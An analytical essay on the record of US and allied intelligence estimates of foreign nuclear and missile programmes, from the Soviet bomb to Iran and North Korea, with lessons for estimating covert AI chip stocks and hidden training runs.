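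Some leaders of the American effort were even more confident than the analysts. Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces this to conversations with American industrialists, who told Groves that the Soviets lacked skilled workers and precision tools. A vice president of Union Carbide estimated that one type of plant would take them at least ten years. Houghton calls the error mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do a job the way one's own country did it. Scientists who had met Soviet physicists before the war tended to give shorter forecasts. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years. His forecast was off by about two years, compared with about sixteen for Groves's.

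### The calcium at Bitterfeld

The analysts had strong evidence that their uranium ceiling was too low. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Very pure calcium can turn uranium compounds into uranium metal for reactor fuel. By mid-January other sources had confirmed the report and said the Soviets required 30 tons a month of calcium so pure that the plant had to distil it.

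Thirty tons a month is 360 tons a year, and American firms made 3 to 5 tons a year. Steury gives the American figure as total US output, but Lowenhaupt says it covered only non-atomic uses. Lowenhaupt's version makes the Bitterfeld orders look more suspicious, because it means ordinary American industry needed almost none of the metal.

American and British intelligence checked the lead carefully. British officers surveyed ordinary uses of calcium in Britain and on the continent to rule out an innocent explanation. An American laboratory tested samples and found them pure enough for reactor fuel. A source with access to the plant's records then produced papers for three rail cars of calcium that left in July 1947 for Elektrostal, near Moscow. German specialists there were making uranium metal for the Soviets.

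The Soviets could make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month from 30 tons of calcium. At that rate they would have used up all the uranium in the analysts' estimate in less than four years. The analysts noted the conflict in a June 1947 report. They wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, but that the estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size. They concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly, rather than that their ore estimate was too low.

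Two years later, the calcium and ore estimates still differed. By mid-1949 there was enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium, but the ore estimate put the probable amount at 850 tons and the possible amount at 1,320. The analysts again favored the ore estimate and assumed one 250-megawatt reactor instead of two, with a heavy-water reactor as the alternative.

The CIA kept its date for the first Soviet bomb even after it raised its estimate of Soviet uranium ore. In July 1948 Hillenkoetter told Truman that geologists now thought the reserves were larger than the CIA had supposed. He raised the estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could have by 1955, to at most 20 if they finished the first in 1953 and at most 50 if they finished it in 1950. But he still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb. If the CIA expected a delay because ore was scarce, the larger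 reserves should have led it to predict an earlier date.

The Bitterfeld papers also contained a clue to the timing. In November 1946 the Soviets sent the plant a set of purity limits taken directly from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced these with more practical ones. Lowenhaupt explains that the Soviets had by then started their first reactor and learned what it needed. At the time, he and his colleagues attributed the change to a smaller experiment.

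Accepting the calcium evidence would have removed the main reason for preferring 1953 to 1950, though it would not have produced an exact date. The evidence indicated how much uranium the Soviets planned to process. At first it pointed to too large a programme, since their first production reactor had a power of only 100 megawatts, but further reactors brought the total to perhaps 700 or 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s. By 1946 the Soviets were also mining usable uranium deposits in the Urals, but Western analysts had no direct evidence of them. The analysts trusted their low ore figure because it came from scientific surveys, and Steury finds that Soviet deception had nothing to do with it.

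### Why the ceiling survived

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, about 16 months after the actual first test. This was much closer than the American estimate of mid-1953, but it also depended mainly on the belief that the Soviets were short of uranium. Britain and the United States shared much of their evidence, including the Bitterfeld reports, so their agreement about uranium was not independent confirmation.

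Espionage explains part of the error. According to Burr, spying on the American programme saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it they would have tested between August 1950 and August 1951, after the CIA's earliest date but still at least about two years before its most probable one. Analysts had considered spying but dismissed it because they thought a country without good ore would gain little from it.

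Historians and officials disagree about what else went wrong. Lowenhaupt blames "hubris", writing that it never occurred to him and his colleagues that their own uranium figure was low or that the Soviets might be planning with full engineering information. Steury suggests that scientifically trained analysts may have been more comfortable with hard data than with reports from spies. He also points to a lack of attention. None of the roughly 80 estimates ORE wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to Soviet atomic energy. Months before the test, an official committee had criticised the office for poor coordination of scientific intelligence.

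Houghton's *The Nuclear Spies* blames the break-up of the centralised wartime atomic intelligence system. In *Book Review Roundtable*, four scholars, including Jackson and Gallagher, find this unconvincing. They note that the Americans learned the truth about Germany's wartime programme by invading Germany and questioning its scientists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Some of the scholars put more weight on false assumptions that went unchallenged after outside scientists left government work.

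The June 1947 report counts against explanations based on access or organisation alone. The analysts had the calcium figures, understood what they meant and wrote them down next to the ore figures, so they did not need better coordination to get that evidence. Better coordination might still have put the ore estimate in front of someone willing to question it, which is closer to the reviewers' point about outside scientists.

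### How the Americans found out

The Soviets did not announce their test, and the United States discovered it only because a separate system monitored the air for fallout. Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners in charge of American atomic energy, had argued in April 1947 that continuous monitoring of the upper atmosphere might be the only way to learn of a foreign test, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. An interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949.

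On 3 September an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. This set off the network's 112th alert; earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111. More flights gathered samples, the British sent up their own aircraft, and the Navy found debris in rainwater. Within three weeks laboratories had shown that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place.

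None of this depended on ORE's date. If the Air Force had waited until shortly before mid-1953 to start watching, the Soviets could have kept their secret for years.

### China and the second route

Analysts of the Chinese programme had aircraft and satellite photographs, which ORE had lacked, but the test dates they forecast still shifted considerably. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, describes a 1962 estimate that China could test by early 1963 but would probably be delayed, perhaps by several years. The Air Force dissented later that year, correctly predicting a test in 1963 or 1964.

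New photographs then revealed a reactor at Baotou. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) said that China had begun a more ambitious programme than analysts had thought likely. They now believed China could test a plutonium bomb by early 1964.

The failed estimate was a Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE), a joint judgement that the US intelligence agencies write at short notice. CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, reported that satellites had photographed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nor in western China, surrounded by bunkers and instrument sites. The agencies were convinced that this was a nuclear test site and thought it could be ready in about two months.

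But they did not think China would have a device ready to test. Baotou was the only production reactor they had found, and they believed it had started no earlier than late 1963. They allowed at least 18 months from then to finish a device, which meant mid-1965 at the earliest. So they placed the test after the end of 1964, while warning that an earlier one "cannot be ruled out".

The analysts admitted that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site with no bomb nearly ready. Their explanation was that China might start work early at Lop Nor because the site was so remote, and that progress was uneven across the programme. For example, they thought a uranium-enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule. They also judged it unlikely that China had another reactor, although they had photographed only about half the places where one might be.

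In September the Soviet ambassador told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts replied that most of their evidence still pointed to a date after 1964. *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Chamberlain, 1964), an internal CIA memorandum, withdrew the August judgement only on 15 October, the day before China tested its bomb. A second look at the photographs had shown that Baotou had the power supply for an earlier start, and Chamberlain now thought a test could come at any time.

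Chamberlain was right about the timing but wrong about the material. He had ruled out Lanzhou because the plant was only partly complete. When the Air Force analysed the debris, it found uranium-235, not plutonium, and according to Burr the source was Lanzhou. The agencies remained unsure for months. In the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), they guessed that Lanzhou had partly enriched the uranium and another process had completed the enrichment, and they did not entirely rule out a foreign supplier.

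This case is weaker evidence for the sceptics than the Soviet one. The August estimate missed by eleven weeks, if the end of 1964 counts as its date, and the analysts had said they were not very confident in it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had also announced in late September that a test might come soon. The photographs of Lop Nor pointed to a test about two months from late August, which was right to within two weeks. The analysts would have done better to trust the visible preparations than their estimate of China's plutonium.

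The two cases are also a biased sample, because historians study bombs that arrived earlier than forecast more closely than forecasts that came true. They show that a ceiling can fail badly, but not how often this happens. Other estimates were too high, and intelligence forecasts that have been scored for accuracy did better than these two cases suggest.

### What carries over to chips

Chip counts resemble the uranium estimate in that analysts estimate the supply of a scarce input and derive from it what a rival can do. But most of the chip supply is easier to track, because sales records show where most advanced chips went, while geologists had to guess how much uranium lay under Soviet ground. A state can also discover new ore within its borders, but it has to get Taiwanese chips from abroad.

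The resemblance is much closer for chips that China makes itself, since outsiders can only estimate their number. It is also closer for inferior chips. Western analysts gave too little weight to low-grade ore because the American programme had better ore. A forecaster could make the same mistake by assuming that a covert project needs the hardware leading American companies use, when a state that cares little about cost might manage with more chips of lower quality.

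Today's analysts avoid one of ORE's errors. ORE assumed that export controls were working, while Epoch AI estimates how many chips smugglers have got past them. Undercounting by a given factor also distorts a chip-based forecast less. In mid-1949 the calcium implied about 1.8 times as much uranium as the ore estimate's probable figure. If a covert actor's chip stock triples every year, undercounting it by that factor moves the forecast date by only about half a year. ORE's forecast was off by much more because its analysts treated scarce uranium as a reason to expect the whole programme to run slowly.

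China's use of Lanzhou is a more worrying precedent because it suggests that an analyst who measures one route well may give the others too little thought. A covert actor could smuggle chips, make them domestically or rent computing power through a front company. The same thing had happened with the Soviet bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes how the CIA knew the Soviets could make heavy water, one of two materials that allow a reactor to produce plutonium, but did not know they had chosen the other, graphite. The chances of unlikely routes add up, just as they do for unlikely actors. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of supplying enough chips, there is a 27% chance that at least one does.

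Analysts in both cases also saw an observation that didn't fit and explained it away. They would have needed to compare how likely the calcium orders were if the uranium ceiling was right with how likely they were if it was wrong, which forecasters can do formally. But anomalies about chips will usually be harder to interpret. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, had no use outside a nuclear programme, and the tower at Lop Nor had one obvious purpose. A large data centre that draws more power than its declared chips need might be hiding a training run, but it might also be serving ordinary customers or be badly designed.

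The biggest difference is that an atmospheric test scatters radioactive debris across borders, while a training run leaves no such debris and its owner need never announce it. From debris, the Americans learned within weeks that their Soviet forecast was wrong, and in 1964 which material they had misjudged. Analysts who wrongly placed a covert run in 2030 might go on repeating that date, as ORE repeated its Soviet forecast on 20 September 1949, with no equivalent of the weather plane's samples to show them the error.

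## Estimates that ran too high or were reversed

From 1958 to 1960 the US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) within a few years, but in mid-1961 it had four launchers. Moving every forecast date earlier because the Soviet and Chinese bombs had arrived early would have made these missile estimates even worse. The agencies also erred in both directions on Iraq, reversed themselves on Iran and cut about two years from a forecast for North Korea.

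### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched the first satellites soon afterwards. That December, the CIA (1957) estimated that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in service about a year after the first few, and 500 after two or at most three years. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958), issued in August, put dates on this schedule: ten prototypes in 1959, 100 missiles in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962.

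In a footnote, the analysts warned that they had chosen 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to give some measure of what Soviet industry could do, and that the numbers did "not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". They also admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy the missiles. Without the footnote, however, the numbers looked like forecasts. A White House staff summary, *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, gave 500 as what the Soviets "could have" in 1962. The defense secretary then told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

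The agencies reviewed the estimate in November 1958, in the United States Intelligence Board's *Status of the Soviet ICBM Development Program* (1958). They judged that even a programme aiming at 500 missiles would so far have produced too little activity for American intelligence to detect. That may have been true, but it meant that finding nothing gave them no reason to lower the number. The CIA's representative even took a lull in testing as a sign of deployment. The Soviets had apparently tested only one ICBM between June and October, and the only reasonable explanation he could find was that they were sending missiles to field units for trials.

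In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. According to Parkinson and Potter, a CIA paper accepted this as fact that June. By August there was better evidence of a slower pace. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by July, but there had been only 25. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort.

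The next major estimate, the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, approved in February 1960, was meant to forecast what the Soviets would do rather than what they could do. It described its critical feature as a judgement about how large a force the Soviets wanted. That judgement was based partly on how many missiles an attacker would need to damage American bomber bases. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of the range matched the output of one missile plant and the high end the output of two. The "probable" force therefore still combined possible production with presumed need, and nobody had found an operational launch site away from the test range.

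The table gives the launchers that the agencies expected, with the actual numbers as analysts reconstructed them later in the 1960s.

| Date | Majority, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Majority, June 1961 | Majority, September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (as of September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | | 38 |
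| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

Analysts can predict roughly when a programme will start and still badly misjudge how big it will be. The majority's 1960 figure for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The error looks much smaller when measured in time. The agencies expected 35 launchers in mid-1960 and the Soviets had 38 in mid-1962, so that part of the forecast was about two years early. The agencies were closer still on when deployment would begin. They expected the first ten missiles by January 1960, and the Soviets had four launchers by the middle of that year.

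Some analysts saw early on that the lack of evidence was informative. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require numerous factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000. American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large areas of the Soviet Union, which could explain why nobody had found the launch sites, but not why there was no trace of an effort on that scale.

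The U.S. Intelligence Community's next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (August 1960), left the argument unresolved. It gave three possible programmes for mid-1963, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers. The head of Army intelligence objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force preferred the figure of 700 and thought American intelligence was failing to detect the missiles.

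*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's overview for the CIA, describes the problem as proving a negative, which only photographs of every likely launch area could do. President Eisenhower had stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, and they ended for good after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. In May 1961, the CIA cut its estimate for the middle of that year from 150 launchers to between 50 and 100, according to its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

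Satellites then photographed two ICBM complexes in June and July. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, had also reported that the missile gap was a hoax. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 1961), issued that September, lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. This correction came just over three years after the August 1958 estimate. The new range for mid-1963 was 75 to 125, which included the actual figure of 91.

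The agencies now thought that the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller model. Analysts had treated continued test flights of the first missile as their best evidence that the Soviets would deploy it widely, but the flights did not show what Soviet leaders would choose to build.

Bird and Bird partly blame self-interest, because the Air Force's share of the defence budget depended on the size of the Soviet threat. This helps explain why the Air Force's estimates were the highest, but even the lowest estimates, from the Army and Navy, were too high. In 1960 those two services favoured a projection of 200 launchers by mid-1963, more than twice the actual number. The agencies did not exaggerate everything, however. Their estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers held up in September 1961,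 and they found that the Soviets apparently wanted more of them than the agencies had supposed.

### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

American agencies first underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. According to The New York Times, arms inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been far closer to an atomic bomb than outsiders had thought. The agencies remained preoccupied with the programme throughout the 1990s.

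In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They gave six reasons, which the Senate Intelligence Committee later examined. They said Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes, magnets, high-speed balancing machines and machine tools, that it was bringing its weapons specialists back together, and that there was activity at several suspect sites. A presidential commission found that the agencies had based their judgement chiefly on the tubes (passage reprinted by OnTheIssues, 2005).

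High-strength aluminium tubes can be used in centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but Iraq could also use them to make conventional rockets. Most US intelligence agencies thought the tubes Iraq tried to buy were for centrifuges. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were for rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Iraq had a rocket programme, so it could be expected to try to buy tubes whether or not it also had a nuclear programme.

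The NIE could treat the purchase as proof only because it also claimed that the tubes exceeded the requirements of any non-nuclear use. The Senate Intelligence Committee found this claim incorrect. The Committee also considered a report that Saddam Hussein took a personal interest in the tubes. If true, the report meant that the purchase was a high priority, but Iraq could have wanted the tubes for rockets. Most agencies wrongly ruled out non-nuclear uses for the tubes and acted on that conclusion, whereas analysts had correctly ruled out innocent uses for the Bitterfeld calcium but failed to act.

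The public heard little of this disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the classified NIE with the version released before the war and found that the public version used phrases such as "most analysts assess" instead of saying that the Energy and State departments had dissented on the nuclear programme. It also left out a box giving the agencies' confidence in each main judgement.

In March 2003, five months after the NIE, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that there was no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. His report did not change the American position. The official correction came only after the invasion. According to the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, a search team found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. The team published its full findings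 nearly two years after the NIE.

The surprise of 1991 taught analysts that Iraq could hide a large nuclear programme, so a lack of evidence no longer reassured them. This probably made the mistake of 2002 easier to make. Vice President Dick Cheney expressed a similar attitude in September 2002, when he said of the tubes that the government had perhaps 10, 20 or 30% of the evidence and that this part showed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. On that reasoning, the missing evidence could only strengthen the case, even though most of it might have concerned ordinary rocket work or not existed at all.

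Overcorrection cannot be the whole explanation, because it would have pushed estimates up throughout the 1990s. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argues that the unclassified assessments were fairly reasonable until the October 2002 NIE. Early that year the agencies still agreed that war and inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's banned weapons. The Senate committee blamed groupthink and poor analysis rather than pressure from the administration, but long-standing habits do not easily explain a sudden change. The memory of 1991 may have mattered mainly by making analysts less resistant to changing their minds once the tubes and a government inclined towards war gave them a reason to.

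### Iran's intentions and its uranium

In May 2005 the agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). In November 2007 they judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, and they no longer claimed to know whether it intended to build such weapons. If the later judgement was right, Iran had stopped before the 2005 estimate, and the agencies took about four years to find out.

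Treverton (2013), in *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a study written for the CIA, describes how the 2007 estimate almost repeated the mistake. A nearly final draft in early June 2007 kept the 2005 judgements. But new intelligence had begun to arrive in the first half of the year, and when the drafters began to understand it, they stopped to re-evaluate their work.

After the Iraq failure, the agencies had tightened their procedures. They explained what they meant by words such as "probably", and the organisations that collected intelligence had to review their own sources. According to Treverton, the June draft had already gone through these procedures and still reached the old conclusion, which counts against the idea that the new Iran judgement was an overcorrection by analysts afraid of starting another war on false evidence. He also notes that senior officials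 repeated the main findings many times through early 2012, and that later information tended to confirm them.

Many readers took the opening sentence to mean that Iran was no longer close to a bomb. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, excluding Iran's declared enrichment plants. Those plants were still running and mattered most for how soon Iran could have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

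The agencies reversed their view of what Iran was doing but barely changed their estimate of when it could have enough material. In 2005 they thought it could do so by the end of the decade if it progressed faster than it had so far. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2007) put the earliest possible date at late 2009, but called that very unlikely and thought a date between 2010 and 2015 more probable.

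In a forecast that multiplies the chance that a project exists by the chance that it finishes in time, the new intelligence mainly changed the first probability. News reports that Iran had "stopped" and warnings that it was two years from having enough uranium could both be accurate. The 2007 NIE itself warned that its ten-year horizon was better suited to estimating capabilities than intentions.

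### North Korea's missile

In July 2017 the US Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that North Korea could have a reliable nuclear-capable ICBM in 2018. The agency's previous estimate was 2020, according to CBS News. *North Korea Could Cross ICBM Threshold Next Year* (Nakashima, Fifield and Warrick, 2017) reported that the agency changed its estimate because recent missile tests showed faster progress than many analysts had believed possible.

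CNN (2017) also described the change as two years, but gave the previous estimate as three to five years, or 2020 to 2022. Subtracting two years from that range gives 2018 to 2020, not early 2018. The reports apparently compared the earliest date in each estimate and included little about how far the later dates had moved.

Reports also left some doubt about what would happen in 2018. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *North Korea advances rapidly in its ability to strike U.S., experts warn* (2017) reported that the programme would move from a prototype to production. An official told CNN that North Korea could get a missile "off the ground", but that its guidance and its ability to survive re-entry into the atmosphere were still uncertain. South Korean intelligence thought the North did not yet have re-entry technology, since it had nowhere to test it. A forecaster could call the 2018 date right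 if the missile only had to fly far enough, but premature if it also had to deliver a working warhead reliably.

The DIA also judged that month that North Korea had made a nuclear warhead small enough for a missile. WGBH's *North Korea Reportedly Capable of Making Nuclear-Tipped Missiles* (2017) points out that the DIA had believed this with "moderate confidence" four years earlier. The agency had become more certain, but its view of North Korea's abilities had changed less than the headlines suggested. Although another American estimate had just proved too slow, American intelligence may have overestimated the size of North Korea's arsenal that same summer. It credited the country with up to 60 nuclear weapons, while some independent experts thought the real number was much smaller.

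The DIA could revise its date quickly because missile tests, unlike training runs, are visible from outside.

### The same mistakes in a count of hidden chips

The AI Futures Project's median of 1.5 million H100e, like the 1958 figure of 500 missiles, is an estimate of what a competent effort could achieve, and people could easily repeat it without that condition. An analyst might make a similar mistake with a Chinese chip factory by estimating its maximum output and assigning all of it to a secret cluster, as the agencies did with the output of one or two missile plants. The factory may run below capacity or sell to ordinary customers. The government may also decide that its current chips are too poor to install in large numbers and wait for the next generation, as the Soviets did with their first ICBM.

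In 1961 Roger Hilsman, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, suggested a partial remedy, which was for the agencies to publish both the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had. Chip counts could be reported the same way. A ceiling of a million H100e is compatible with a best guess of 100,000, and a government can use the ceiling to plan its defences and the best guess to judge whether a rival is cheating. By Inlow's method, anyone who claims that a million hidden H100e are already running should also be able to say what traces of a gigawatt power supply they would expect to find.

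Analysts would probably overcorrect after a surprise. Suppose they believe that a state has 600,000 hidden H100e, 200,000 of them smuggled, and customs officers then discover that smugglers moved twice as many as anyone thought. The new total should be 800,000. Analysts embarrassed by the mistake might double the whole estimate to 1.2 million because they had already underestimated this state once. If the stock triples every year, the extra 400,000 chips bring the forecast date forward by only about four and a half months. Tripling the estimated chance that a secret training project exists, from 20% to 60%, would distort the forecast far more, because it triples the probability of a covert run by every date. Smugglers also supply ordinary companies, so the discovery might justify only a small increase in that chance.

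Most purchases that analysts see will be ambiguous, like the tubes. A front company that orders transformers, cooling equipment and network switches may be building a secret training cluster or a commercial data centre. Someone who already suspects a secret cluster will find all three orders suspicious, but they are weak evidence if any large data centre would need them. The six reasons in the Iraq NIE were ambiguous in a somewhat similar way. Once analysts believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the magnets and balancing machines probably looked more like centrifuge equipment too.

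Repetition can make a single observation look like several. The news outlets that reported North Korea's 2018 date apparently all relied on one DIA assessment, and South Korea's similar revision presumably drew on the same missile tests. Reports of chip smuggling could spread in the same way, with a newspaper, a think tank and two governments all relying on one trader's account. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden cluster exists, then receives a tip that is three times as likely if it does. She should raise her estimate to 25%. If three agencies repeat the same tip and she counts it as three independent tips, she will reach 75%.

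A government might also exaggerate its computing power to impress rivals or to persuade them that export controls are useless. The American committee that reviewed the missile estimate in 1958 expected the Soviets to bluff, and predicted that they would let foreigners see a few missiles "inadvertently". CIA analysts still accepted Khrushchev's claim about mass production a few months later, because they had little to check it against. A state that acquires chips covertly has reason to understate how many it owns, but its officials may overstate how many its factories can make. Official claims could therefore make a chip count too high or too low, and an analyst who discounted all of them as boasts would sometimes undercount.

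## The view that the record is better than its famous failures

The best-known intelligence forecasts are usually the ones that failed, because inquiries and journalists revisit an estimate after a surprise, but hardly anyone revisits one that correctly said a country would not build a bomb. Alexander Bollfrass, a political scientist who compared American, British and German estimates of foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War, argues in Good Authority that public inquiries expose an agency's failures and overlook its ordinary competence. By his count, American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time.

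A list of failures can make a forecasting record look much worse than it is. Suppose an agency makes 200 forecasts and gets 180 right, and historians then write about eight of the failures and two of the successes. Someone who read only those ten histories would think the agency was wrong 80% of the time, when its real error rate was 10%.

People may also remember an event as a surprise even though analysts expected it. Ryan and Keeley point out in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that before the Soviets launched the first satellite in October 1957, the CIA had published two National Intelligence Estimates of when they could do so. Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, doubted that the government had ever been caught by surprise, "even on Sputnik". But defenders of the agencies can be as selective about successes as critics are about failures, so a fair test has to score every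 forecast in a set chosen without looking at the results.

### Turning words into scores

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky. But if generals say 70% before each of a hundred battles, they should win about 70 of them. Forecasters are well calibrated when their probabilities match how often the events happen.

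A useful forecaster needs to be well calibrated and also able to tell which events will happen, a skill called discrimination. If 30% of suspected states go on to build a bomb, someone who gives each of them a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the builders from the rest. The Brier score, a common measure, rewards both skills. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

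Most intelligence estimates express probability in words instead of numbers, and readers can misunderstand them. American military planners gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds. To score a forecast such as "State X will probably seek nuclear weapons", a researcher has to choose a number for "probably" (say 75%), a deadline, and the evidence that would count as seeking them. Nobody can score the claim that State X "could" seek them, because any outcome fits it.

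Abbot Smith, a senior CIA official, wrote in a 1969 article for the CIA that he had tried to score the agencies' estimates and found it impossible. He would have had to check at least 25,000 judgements to cover nearly twenty years. He also thought that many of them were so easy that a high score would mean about as much as a professional baseball team's record against amateurs. Later researchers reduced the number of judgements by scoring one subject or one office at a time, but the objection about easy questions applies to their results too.

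### Which countries wanted the bomb

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored American agencies' judgements about which countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of the testable judgements from 1957 to 1966 were correct, he reports. A judgement counted as correct if the agencies gave an event more than a 50% chance and it happened within the stated period, or gave it less than 50% and it did not. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* reports 199 testable judgements and another 54 that were too vague to score.

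The average hides a large improvement. The agencies were right 39% of the time in 1957 and 56% in 1958, but about 87% of the time from 1960 to 1966. Their stated probabilities also became much more reliable, as the most common ones show:

| Stated probability | Came true, 1957–58 | Came true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 1 | 3 of 35 |
| 20% | 0 of 3 | 4 of 25 |
| 75% | 6 of 17 | 25 of 33 |
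| 95% | 4 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| 100% | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |

In the late 1950s, fewer than half of the events the agencies called certain happened. By the 1960s nearly all of them did, and events they put at 75% happened almost exactly that often. But about 9% of the events they ruled out still happened, and that kind of error is the most dangerous for someone looking for covert projects.

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. They reviewed more than 200 of their own past estimates between 1955 and 1962, including the 1958 estimate of which countries might build nuclear weapons. He also tested several other explanations for the improvement. Spy satellites arrived at about the right time, but they photographed countries such as China and India, while the estimates that improved were largely about allies such as West Germany and Japan. The board that supervised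 the estimates had replaced five of its 13 members by 1958 but had no further noticeable turnover by 1960, when accuracy jumped. The improvement also did not come from the agencies making vaguer estimates.

This makes learning the most likely explanation, although Miller reaches it mostly by elimination. The 199 judgements also come from estimates in only seven years, so they are far from independent. If analysts decided around 1960 that most American allies did not want the bomb, that one change would have corrected dozens of judgements.

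Smith's worry about easy questions is partly justified here. The agencies were right every time about 19 countries, including Albania, Denmark and Portugal, but made no more than five judgements about any of them. They also did well on harder cases, with 13 of 15 judgements correct for China, 15 of 18 for India and 9 of 11 for Israel. When they predicted in the 1960s that a country would pursue nuclear weapons, they were right 84% of the time, so their accuracy did not come only from predicting that countries would not.

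A comparison with a simple rule supports this. A forecaster who always gave the average frequency for the period would have had a Brier score of 0.243 in the late 1950s and 0.230 in the 1960s for the countries that the agencies had marked as intelligence targets. The agencies scored 0.520 and then 0.065. In the late 1950s they would have done better to ignore what they knew about individual countries, but in the 1960s that knowledge helped them a great deal.

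### Three agencies, two programmes

Bollfrass reports in his article that continental European agencies got half of their estimates wrong, so the high American and British scores do not apply to intelligence agencies in general. His later study, Bollfrass (2021), *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, gives no such percentages but examines more closely how the United States, Britain and West Germany assessed India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 and decided on an arsenal in 1989, while Argentina probably never intended to build weapons.

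Bollfrass used these cases to test three ideas about what affects accuracy. One was that analysts overestimate states with nuclear rivals, which the Indian case partly supported and the Argentine case did not. Another was that international commitments help analysts. They generally did, especially when inspectors visited the sites. But all three agencies wrongly assumed that India would not use safeguarded foreign technology for an explosion, so the Americans and British did not expect the 1974 test.

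The third idea was that more information makes estimates more accurate. This was true of current facilities, which the agencies usually described well, but more information about intentions did not reliably help. India was an open democracy that did not hide its facilities, so analysts had plenty of evidence about what it might do, but they struggled to interpret it. In August 1972 American analysts put the chance of an Indian nuclear test in the next several years at roughly even. They then paid less attention to India and gave no warning before the test.

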